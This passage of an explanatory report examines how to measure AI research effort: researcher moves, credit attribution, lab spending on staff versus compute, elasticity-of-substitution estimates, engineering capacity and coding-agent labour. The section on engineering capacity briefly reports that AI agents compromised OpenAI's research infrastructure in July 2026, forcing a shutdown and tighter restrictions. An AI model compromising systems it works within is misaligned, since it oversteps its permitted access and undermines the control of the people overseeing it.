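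Staff moves can also depend on money. Axios notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings could give them an advantage in recruiting. In November 2026, TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that Anthropic's coding product Claude Code had lost three leading staff members in two weeks, just before the company's listing. If Claude Code later improved more slowly, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their absence or the other changes that come with going public.

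Employers tend to recruit people who have just had a success, and some of that success is luck. By Sinatra and colleagues' figures, a physicist whose latest paper has ten times the typical number of citations can expect the next one to have only about 1.5 times the typical number. A laboratory that hired this physicist might think the move had gone badly, even if moving had no effect on the physicist's work.

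People also leave together, which brings back the problem of Ben and Carla. Noam Shazeer announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Later events at Google can't separate the effects of losing each of them, but comparing what happens at their new companies might help. That comparison isn't possible when a whole group goes to the same company. xAI complained in court about eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

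Axios reports that a prominent hire can attract more recruits and a prominent departure can lead to more departures. It seems fair to count the extra recruits as part of the person's contribution to the new laboratory, but they add much less to the field's total effort, because most of them would have been working on AI somewhere else.

### Knowledge and compute that come with a move

A new employee brings knowledge as well as ability. xAI alleged that former employees took source code and other confidential information to OpenAI. A judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to misappropriate secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's view that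 asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

Companies worry about what people take with them when they leave. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade secret lawsuits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. Apple and OpenAI have each accused the other of obtaining secrets through hiring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined it, but the case is about devices, not AI research.

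For measuring contributions, it doesn't matter whether the knowledge was secret or how anyone obtained it. Suppose a researcher produces new ideas worth 2 points a year at any laboratory and also knows experimental results worth 10 points to a competitor. The new laboratory gains 12 points in the first year, while the old one loses only 2 because it still has the results. Someone who looked only at the new laboratory's first-year gain would give the researcher six times the right weight. Comparing the gain with the loss would reveal the error, and so would checking the second year, when the researcher adds only 2 points.

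Knowledge that is new to only one company can still speed up the field by saving that company from repeating expensive work. But this benefit comes once, when the researcher moves, so a forecaster who turned it into a permanent quality weight would count it again every year.

Differences in computing power also make it hard to isolate one researcher's contribution. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered what would limit progress if there were far more skilled labour. Most named the time it takes to run experiments, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for compute. If a researcher gets more results after moving to a better-equipped laboratory, the whole improvement may come from its computers. Laboratories also buy compute and recruit famous researchers at the same time, often with money from the same investors, so looking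 at more moves wouldn't necessarily separate the effect of the compute from that of the researcher.

A company could better estimate one person's contribution by using its own records to compare new arrivals with similar colleagues who have the same compute. Moves made for reasons unrelated to work, such as a partner's new job, would be especially informative. Public reports of moves rarely include enough detail for either comparison.

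### Records of who did what

Another approach is to look for traces of each person's work in the finished product, which doesn't require anyone to change teams. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, did this for papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use. LaTeX users often define their own shortcuts, called macros, and reuse them from paper to paper. If a paper contains a macro that one of its authors has used before, that author probably wrote some of it.

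In a paper by Huber and Lindner, for example, 8 macros matched Huber's earlier work and 40 matched Lindner's, so the method attributes one-sixth of the writing to Huber and five-sixths to Lindner. Yang and colleagues applied the method to 730,914 papers from 1991 to 2023. First authors concentrated more on technical sections, such as methods and results, while last authors, often the senior members of a team, concentrated more on introductions and discussions.

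The researchers compared their results with contribution statements from nearly 1,300 papers. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% were listed as writers in the statements. The method found 69% of all the listed writers. The statements can be biased, however. A comparison with detailed editing records found a moderate correlation but covered only two papers. The method is also likely to miss junior authors, who have had little time to accumulate macros.

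Even a perfect macro-based measure would only measure writing, and someone can make the crucial discovery without writing any of the paper. But the results are a useful warning about relying on reputation. A companion study, *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (Yang, Ginther and Wu, 2025), compared the macro-based shares with an estimate, based on citation patterns, of how much credit other scientists give each author. In teams of six, first authors did 42% more of the work than last authors, as measured by macros, but received 13% less credit. In teams of two, the work was almost equal and the first author received 8% less credit. Career length was a better predictor of who would get the most credit than having contributed the most.

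AI companies' contribution statements can help identify some individual contributions. When a company groups contributors by role, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, an outsider can see who worked on which part of a model and follow the same people from one model to the next. These lists are also less likely than citations to overlook junior staff.

Contributor lists that divide people into groups don't give a separate result for each group. If 1,000 contributors are listed in twenty named groups, their combined work still produces one model. To show what each group added, a laboratory would have to publish how much worse the model becomes without that group's contribution. Researchers often run tests of this kind, called ablations, on parts of a model.

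Ablations can measure the value of a component, but they can't always show how to divide the credit. Suppose a model scores 60 with both a new design and a new set of training data, and 50 with only one or neither. Removing either one lowers the score by 10 points, so the two groups responsible could each truthfully claim all 10, though together they added only 10.

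## Laboratories and compute as the unit

Counting the whole laboratory avoids having to divide the credit for a model among the people who built it. A frontier laboratory's models depend on its researchers, research compute, data, code and unpublished experimental results. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million finding out that a promising method fails at full scale. Its researchers then have an advantage that comes mostly from their employer, because they can avoid that method while equally able people elsewhere may spend another $50 million learning the same thing.

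How strong this case is depends on how much the other inputs contribute and how easily people can replace them.

### What laboratories spend on people and computers

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market. In this breakdown, research and development (R&D) compute covers experiments and final training runs.

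| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. The staff figures include salespeople and managers, so the ratio of compute to researchers' pay is higher. The pattern predates ChatGPT's success. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI projected 2022 costs of $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff.

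Anthropic has since published accounts for its own listing. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It spent $3.2 billion on staff over the same six months (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*).

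In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, almost six times as much as on staff. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts staff costs at $107,000 per employee per month.

Research probably didn't grow as fast as these bills. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, so it presumably needed more compute for customers. It also rented some compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

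Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending in the latest quarter was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. In an online discussion of Epoch AI's data, one participant calculated that headcount was growing by a factor of 3 a year at Anthropic and 1.7 at OpenAI.

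Head-counts are hard to compare between laboratories. Epoch AI counts the staff of the main AI division for Google but the whole company for OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google may work in other divisions. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors.

### A formula for combining people and compute

Large spending on compute doesn't show whether more researchers could make up for having less of it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a combination of inputs can produce. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

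*F* = (*γ* · *K*^*s* + (1 − *γ*) · *L*^*s*)^(1/*s*)

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. The exponent *s* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is a generalized mean of labour and compute, like the one Ahmadpoor and Jones used for co-authors.

To use it, one measures compute and labour relative to their present levels, so that both start at 1. One then raises each to the power *s*, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/*s*. If *σ* is ½, for example, *s* is −1. If the weights are equal and labour quadruples while compute stays the same, the average is ½ · 1 + ½ · ¼ = 0.625. *F* is then 1/0.625, or 1.6, so four times as much labour produces only 1.6 times as much research.

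| *σ* | Relationship between labour and compute | Research with four times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 2.5 | No limit |
| 2 | Substitutes | 2.25 | No limit |
| 1 | Borderline | 2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | Weak complements | 1.9 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 |

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1 − *γ*), the version Davidson suggested for combining compute and labour in future forecasts. When *σ* is below 1, research has a ceiling that adding labour cannot raise. For small increases in labour, the choice of *σ* matters much less.

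### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* for AI research. They started from an equation much like the one behind Davidson's trials, with the combined input *F* in place of the number of researchers:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^*φ* · *F*^*λ*

*A* is now the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, *θ* is a constant, and a *λ* below 1 allows for duplicated work.

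Nobody can observe *F* directly, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what laboratories buy. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use more compute per person. How much more depends on *σ*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their pay and *r* is the price of compute. If *σ* is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute raises compute per person by about 2%.

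Whitfill and Wu applied this to 27 annual observations of individual companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They estimated a *σ* of 2.58, which implies that people and compute are strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, which assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models. Such an experiment takes more compute as models grow, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. The estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

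An invented laboratory shows how the same history can support both conclusions.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times as many |
| Research compute | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 times as much |
| Training compute | 300 | 300,000 | 1,000 times as much |
| Pay relative to the price of compute | 1 | 10 | 10 times as high |
| Compute per person | 1 | 100 | 100 times as much |
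| Near-frontier experiments per person | 1/300 | 1/3,000 | A tenth as many |
| Price of such an experiment relative to pay | 300 | 30,000 | 100 times as high |

If the laboratory's input is measured in compute, pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute and the laboratory used a hundred times as much compute per person, so *σ* is 2. If the input is measured in experiments, the price of an experiment rose a hundredfold relative to pay and the laboratory ran a tenth as many experiments per person, so *σ* is ½. The laboratory appears to have switched readily to something cheaper under the first measure, and to have kept buying something expensive because it couldn't do without it under the second.

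Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They have better data for the compute version, but accounting for the size of training runs changes the estimate enormously, which it shouldn't do if that version were right.

### How much the estimates can bear

The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for researchers, so they used total headcount and assumed that researchers were a constant share of staff. Even the totals are disputed, with press reports since the end of 2023 putting OpenAI's staff at about half of what market-research firms estimate.

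Research compute is a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research cost a third as much as its training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. One of them later worked on an estimate that points to a very different ratio. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final training runs at about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so everything else cost about nine times as much. The figure was about seven times for Z.ai and about three and a half times for MiniMax. This other spending includes experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

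An error in the ratio wouldn't distort *σ* if it were the same factor everywhere, but these companies' ratios differ by a factor of almost three. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, although the second version is supposed to measure how laboratories respond when that number becomes more expensive to maintain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the fact that the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data is less impressive than it looks.

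Their checks leave more doubt than their description suggests. They describe people and compute as substitutes in every check of the first version, but *σ* was 0.89 when they priced compute differently. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include complements. The second version's margin is also wide, and *σ* could be as high as about 0.7 by the larger of the two error estimates.

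Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equally good. Suppose the average researcher in the invented laboratory became twice as able during the period. Pay per unit of ability would then have risen fivefold relative to the price of compute, instead of tenfold, and compute per unit of ability would have risen fiftyfold. The compute-based estimate of *σ* would be 2.4 instead of 2. Estimates of how well compute replaces researchers therefore depend on how one weights the researchers, a problem that measuring whole laboratories was supposed to avoid.

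### Whether compute limits progress

The value of *σ* is central to a dispute about what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves, since laboratories could then add enormous amounts of labour without adding compute. It also matters to a forecaster who counts only researchers, because if labour and compute are strong complements, more researchers would achieve little unless compute grew too.

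Epoch AI argued that compute could stop such an acceleration early, citing an estimated *σ* of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that, with equal weights on labour and compute, a *σ* of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Estimates from other parts of the economy would put the limit between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts even a limit below 30. Abundant labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities.

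These limits depend heavily on the weights. If a laboratory minimises its costs, *γ* should equal compute's current share of research costs. Anthropic's R&D compute probably cost about $6 billion in the first half of 2026, and its entire staff cost $3.2 billion, so a *γ* of two-thirds seems more realistic than a half. With a *σ* of 0.83, this lowers the limit from 32 times to about 8. A limit above 30 would then require a *σ* even closer to 1.

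Davidson has several other reasons for expecting a higher *σ* in AI research than in manufacturing. Most estimates cover responses within a year or so, before companies have had time to reorganise. Over longer periods, companies find ways to use more of whichever input is plentiful, and *σ* appears to be closer to 1. The estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital only roughly doubled, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold increase. And AI can improve through several routes, such as better data or better software around a model. If one of them needs little compute, researchers can concentrate on it.

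The economic estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI research might gain more from better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee, rather than its median employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's argument about superstars. A researcher who can answer a question with half the usual compute effectively doubles the laboratory's supply of compute for that kind of question.

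More efficient algorithms have a similar effect. If they halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are reliable, and that the number of these experiments stays the same because the largest models grow to use all the available compute.

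Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also argues that past progress is evidence against the objection. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

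This is a strong argument against a *σ* of zero, which would mean nothing could make up for the lost experiments. It is weaker against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for some of the loss. Researchers may also have become better at extrapolating from small experiments, and nobody knows how long that improvement can continue.

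Davidson's best guess is a *σ* between 0.83 and 1. He says this range makes little difference in the early stages of an acceleration. But if labour and compute have equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 10 times as fast at a *σ* of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at a *σ* of 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite any bottleneck, better software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

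### What a researcher is worth at different laboratories

Complementarity is a problem for personal quality weights even if *σ* is fairly high. Suppose laboratories A and B each have 100 units of labour, but A has 100 units of compute and B has 10. Each considers hiring a researcher who would add 10 units of labour. The CES formula with equal weights gives the increase in each laboratory's research.

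| *σ* | Gain at A | Gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 | 5 |
| 2.58 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.15 |

A fixed weight is correct only in the first row. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, the researcher adds about a third more at A than at B. If *σ* is 0.5, the researcher adds almost nothing at B, which needs computers more than talent, and over thirty times as much at A.

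The same thing can happen inside a laboratory, because managers have good reason to give their best people more compute. Suppose two researchers have abilities of 4 and 1, and each one's output is the square root of the product of their ability and their compute. If they share 10 units of compute equally, the stronger researcher produces twice as much as the weaker one. The laboratory maximizes their combined output by giving the stronger researcher 8 units and the weaker one 2, and the stronger one then produces four times as much as the weaker one. This raises their combined output by only about 5%, but it doubles the ratio between their individual outputs, although their abilities are the same as before.

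### Lost scientists and lost buildings

The best historical comparison suggests that people are a more important input than capital, though the evidence above might suggest otherwise. After 1933, the Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German and Austrian universities, most of them because they were Jewish. Allied bombing later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how the two losses affected science departments.

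Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings to bombing lowered it by about 0.05. The loss of scientists still affected output decades later, but the effect of the bombing didn't last. Losing eminent scientists did the most harm, partly because departments then found it harder to attract other good researchers.

This is good evidence that people can matter more than the places they work in, and that the best people matter most. But buildings are a poor stand-in for compute, because a large AI experiment can't run without chips, whereas a mathematician can work in a borrowed room. The finding that the damage faded may apply to AI laboratories better than the finding that it was small to begin with. Universities could rebuild with money, and AI laboratories can buy more chips, but it is much harder to replace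 a group of scientists who made each other more productive and attracted others.

Able people can attract capital, so part of a laboratory's compute may result from the quality of its staff. According to Contrary Research, a group of OpenAI employees, including its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They lost access to OpenAI's computers, but five years later Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on its own computers. However, Anthropic has been unusually successful, and its founders left as investors were becoming eager to fund AI.

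### Counting laboratories

The founding of Anthropic also shows a problem with counting laboratories. It immediately raised the count from one to two, although the same people were working in the field. Mergers have the opposite effect. When Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, a forecaster who counted laboratories would have recorded a fall in research effort, although the merger did not reduce the number of computers.

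Acquisitions can also blur a laboratory's boundaries. SpaceX has bought xAI (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), but few people would count rocket engineers as AI researchers. Google and Meta use their chips for AI research, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI therefore estimates only a range for Google DeepMind, between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This measure converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

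The laboratories also differ widely in size. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. A plain count gives each a weight of 1, although OpenAI spent about 35 times as much. A plain count also doesn't reflect growth. Anthropic still counts as one laboratory, although its annual compute spending is about 90 times what it was in 2023.

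A forecaster could fix this by weighting laboratories by size, but the sum of the weights might still not measure total effort. Suppose an important experiment takes 5 units of compute. Ten laboratories with 1 unit each can't run it, while one laboratory with 10 units can run it twice. Merging the ten could therefore raise effective effort without adding resources. It would also keep them from unknowingly repeating one another's failures. But ten independent laboratories might try ideas that a single laboratory's managers would reject.

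Laboratories also learn from each other. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less experimentation, because they can learn from published work, from rumours, or just from seeing that something is possible. These companies can also train on the leaders' output. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits Denain and Wu's explanation, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If followers do rely on leaders' experiments, some of the research behind MiniMax's models took place at Anthropic, and counting the two laboratories separately misses this.

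### Total spending

Adding up research spending solves several of these problems. A merger or a split leaves the total unchanged, large laboratories count for more than small ones, and the total rises when laboratories grow.

Weighting laboratories by spending has some theoretical support. If they all pay the same prices, minimise their costs, and get twice as much research from twice as much of every input, then a laboratory that spends ten times as much as another does ten times as much research. The forecaster doesn't need to know *σ*, which measures how well people can replace computers, because each laboratory has already chosen the best mix of the two. In practice, laboratories pay different prices. A company that has to rent chips at short notice gets less research for its money, so its spending overstates how much research it does.

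Comparing different years is harder, because prices change. Suppose a laboratory divides its research budget equally between staff and compute. Over the next few years its budget doubles, pay doubles, and the price of compute halves. If *σ* is 0, the laboratory can do 1.6 times as much research as before. If *σ* is 1, it can do twice as much, and if *σ* is 2, two and a half times as much, because it can more easily substitute cheap compute for staff. Dividing the budget by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues do, would show no growth.

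Total company spending is also a poor measure of research spending. Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, but Nolan reports that the third-quarter figure included $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. A forecaster would have to subtract such charges and the cost of the compute that serves customers, and many laboratories don't publish enough detail to do this.

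## Engineering capacity and AI agents as the unit

Two laboratories with the same staff, chips and budget can get very different amounts of research done. If researchers at one can start an experiment within an hour, while those at the other spend a week fixing crashes first, the first laboratory will test more ideas. Engineering capacity is a laboratory's ability to build, run and debug experiments and training runs, whoever or whatever does the work. It differs from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, so a laboratory with excellent engineers may still test bad ideas.

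An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a company can lose engineering capacity while keeping its compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, fell sharply while teams reorganised their work, although the company still had its researchers and chips. Part of the fall came from a deliberate two-week pause on the newest models, so its size doesn't measure the effect of the infrastructure disruption alone.

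### What a training run needs

Training a frontier model takes much work besides inventing a better method. Someone has to clean the data and deliver it fast enough to keep the chips busy, divide the model among thousands of chips, and write the tests that show whether a change helped. The run also has to recover each time hardware breaks. OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these stages can hold up the whole process, which is the weak-link pattern of the O-ring model.

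Much of this work is both research and engineering. If training is slow because the chips have to exchange results after every step, a team can find a faster way to exchange them or a learning method that needs fewer exchanges. Piskala (2026) argues in *The AI Roles Continuum* that laboratories now want people who can judge between such solutions. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title and says that engineers are often the first authors of its papers. One newly hired research scientist at Meta expected mainly to write software.

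Piskala relies on job advertisements and companies' descriptions of themselves, which are better evidence of what employers ask for than of how people spend their time. But the overlap still makes a count of "researchers" unreliable. OpenAI applies the word to everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A laboratory with a narrower definition would report fewer researchers for the same work.

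### Measuring engineering capacity

The most obvious measure is the number of experiments a laboratory completes each month. Another is the delay between having an idea and seeing the result. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments at once and waits a month for the results completes as many as one that runs ten at a time and waits three days. But the second laboratory can learn from each batch before choosing the next, so it gets ten chances a month to change direction instead of one.

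Laboratories publish little of either kind of data. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Its researchers were using coding agents more, but they also had much more compute, so the record can't be attributed to engineering alone. For the delay, OpenAI offers only indirect signs of improvement. Researchers are posting fewer requests for technical help. Attendance has fallen at the regular sessions that several teams held to help people fix their experiments, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

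When surveys ask staff how much AI helps them, the wording of the question matters. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR expects questions about speed to produce higher figures. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may have been worth only an hour of work. METR has also tried estimating productivity from 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's sessions with a coding agent, which avoids relying on memory.

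### Three inputs in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts AI progress with separate inputs for coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. It first combines the coding done by people and AI into one total. A CES formula, like the one for labour and compute in the previous section, then turns coding labour and compute into a rate of experimentation, *F*. Finally, the model multiplies this by the laboratory's average research taste, *T*:

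research effort = *T* · *F*

If *σ* is ½, as in the earlier example, quadrupling coding labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6. Quadrupling average taste multiplies it by four, since each experiment becomes four times as useful. Better taste can therefore make up for a shortage of compute in a way that more programming can't, although the model limits how good taste can become.

The current version dates from August 2026. Three forecasters at the AI Futures Project each chose a value for how much more useful a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo chose 4, and Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. Lifland raised his from 3.7 after seeing early results from a test of research taste. These ratios are smaller than the sixfold speed-up in Davidson's survey of eight researchers, but that question asked about employees' overall ability.

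The model also assumes that taste rises by the same percentage with each standard deviation of ability. The forecasters checked this against a survey of twelve people, and the answers fitted it well. One of them advised taking the results "with a huge grain of salt".

Averaging taste across a laboratory gives its few best researchers little weight. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and the top three, at three standard deviations above the median, each have four times the median taste. The average is then about 1.11 times the median. If median researchers replaced the top three, the average would fall by less than 1%. But if those three chose the experiments for everyone, the laboratory might work as though its average taste were four times the median, making its research 3.6 times as fast.

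In an online discussion of the model, a reader objected to the average, arguing that the best people set the direction for everyone else. One of the forecasters replied that they had meant to replace it but hadn't had time. A more faithful version would have to track how much compute each person controls. So the assumed gap of 4 between individuals affects the result much less than the rule for combining them.

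How much AI adds to coding labour is also uncertain. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI doubles coding speed at the leading companies. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 times.

The forecasters also offer a simple calculation in which the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. On Kokotajlo's figures, a speed-up of 20 would mark the point where a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching 20 takes about 21 months from a speed-up of 2, 13 months from 4, and 33 months from 1.2. The disagreement about how much engineering capacity laboratories have today therefore changes the forecast date by well over a year.

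### When one researcher directs many agents

A researcher-year has always covered people of different ability, but it used to include roughly one person's labour. That is no longer true at OpenAI. Until June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

In a laboratory of 1,000 people, this ratio means 3,100 agent-workdays a day. The laboratory's daily effort is then 1,310 human workdays if an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human workday, and 4,100 if the two are worth the same. The head-count is 1,000 in both cases, as it was before the laboratory used agents.

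Nobody knows how many human workdays one agent-workday equals. An agent can write in minutes what would take a programmer a day, or it can run for a day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also found that when agents succeeded at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. Some of the agents' work would have been useless without that help, so adding agent-workdays to human workdays misses part of how agents and people work together.

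Colleagues also differ widely in how much agent labour they use. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of it a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If the heavier user publishes or builds more, the reason could be better judgement or the extra agents. Research compute creates the same difficulty for quality weights.

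Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, measured at those prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch based this estimate on breakpoint fits, which estimate separate growth rates before and after a change in the trend. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report that shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from about $150 in June to $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

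This growth can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's usage to about $2.5 million a day. Spending is also a poor measure of labour because prices change. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by 47% a quarter, so $600 would buy almost twice as much after three months. Spending also depends on how people use agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who spent that much running about 100 agents for a month, and puts the bill at $300,000 with a more economical set-up.

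Counting agents instead of dollars doesn't solve the problem, because what a given number of agents produces depends on how they work together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours on long tasks that a computer could score, such as speeding up software or writing formal proofs. They kept the best result from each arrangement. On all four tasks where they tried a single team of 100, ten separate teams of ten did better, by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the single team also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

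Their explanation uses a formula for the best of *N* independent attempts:

expected best score ≈ *μ* + *σ* · √(2 ln *N*)

Here *μ* is the average score of an attempt and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores (not the elasticity of substitution). Working together raises *μ*, while more separate attempts raise *N*. One large team gets only one attempt, while 100 agents working alone get many attempts with a low average score. In one task, an agent working alone averaged 52 points and a team of ten averaged 79.

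Time isn't interchangeable with agents either. On the same task, running one agent for 12 hours instead of six raised the average score by less than a point, but running two agents for six hours each raised it by more than five. Both options take 12 agent-hours. These results apply to tasks where the best attempt is easy to recognise. In much of research, someone has to judge which attempt is best, and that judgement may be the scarce input.

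### Judgement with the engineering held constant

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure experimental judgement separately from coding. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or AI being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result. The coding agent is the same in every run, and each run has up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

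The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach some level of performance and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard.

| Who designed the experiments | Experiments proposed per run | Compute multiplier |
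|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 0.84 |
| Best human expert on each problem | 49 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 2.30 |

Opus 5.5 beat the best expert while proposing half as many experiments, and GPT-4 proposed the most in the table and achieved the least. This is a serious problem for measuring effort by the number of experiments. Part of the difference comes from what counts as an experiment, since at least one recent model often bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. But when Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, it did about three times as many training runs and scored no better.

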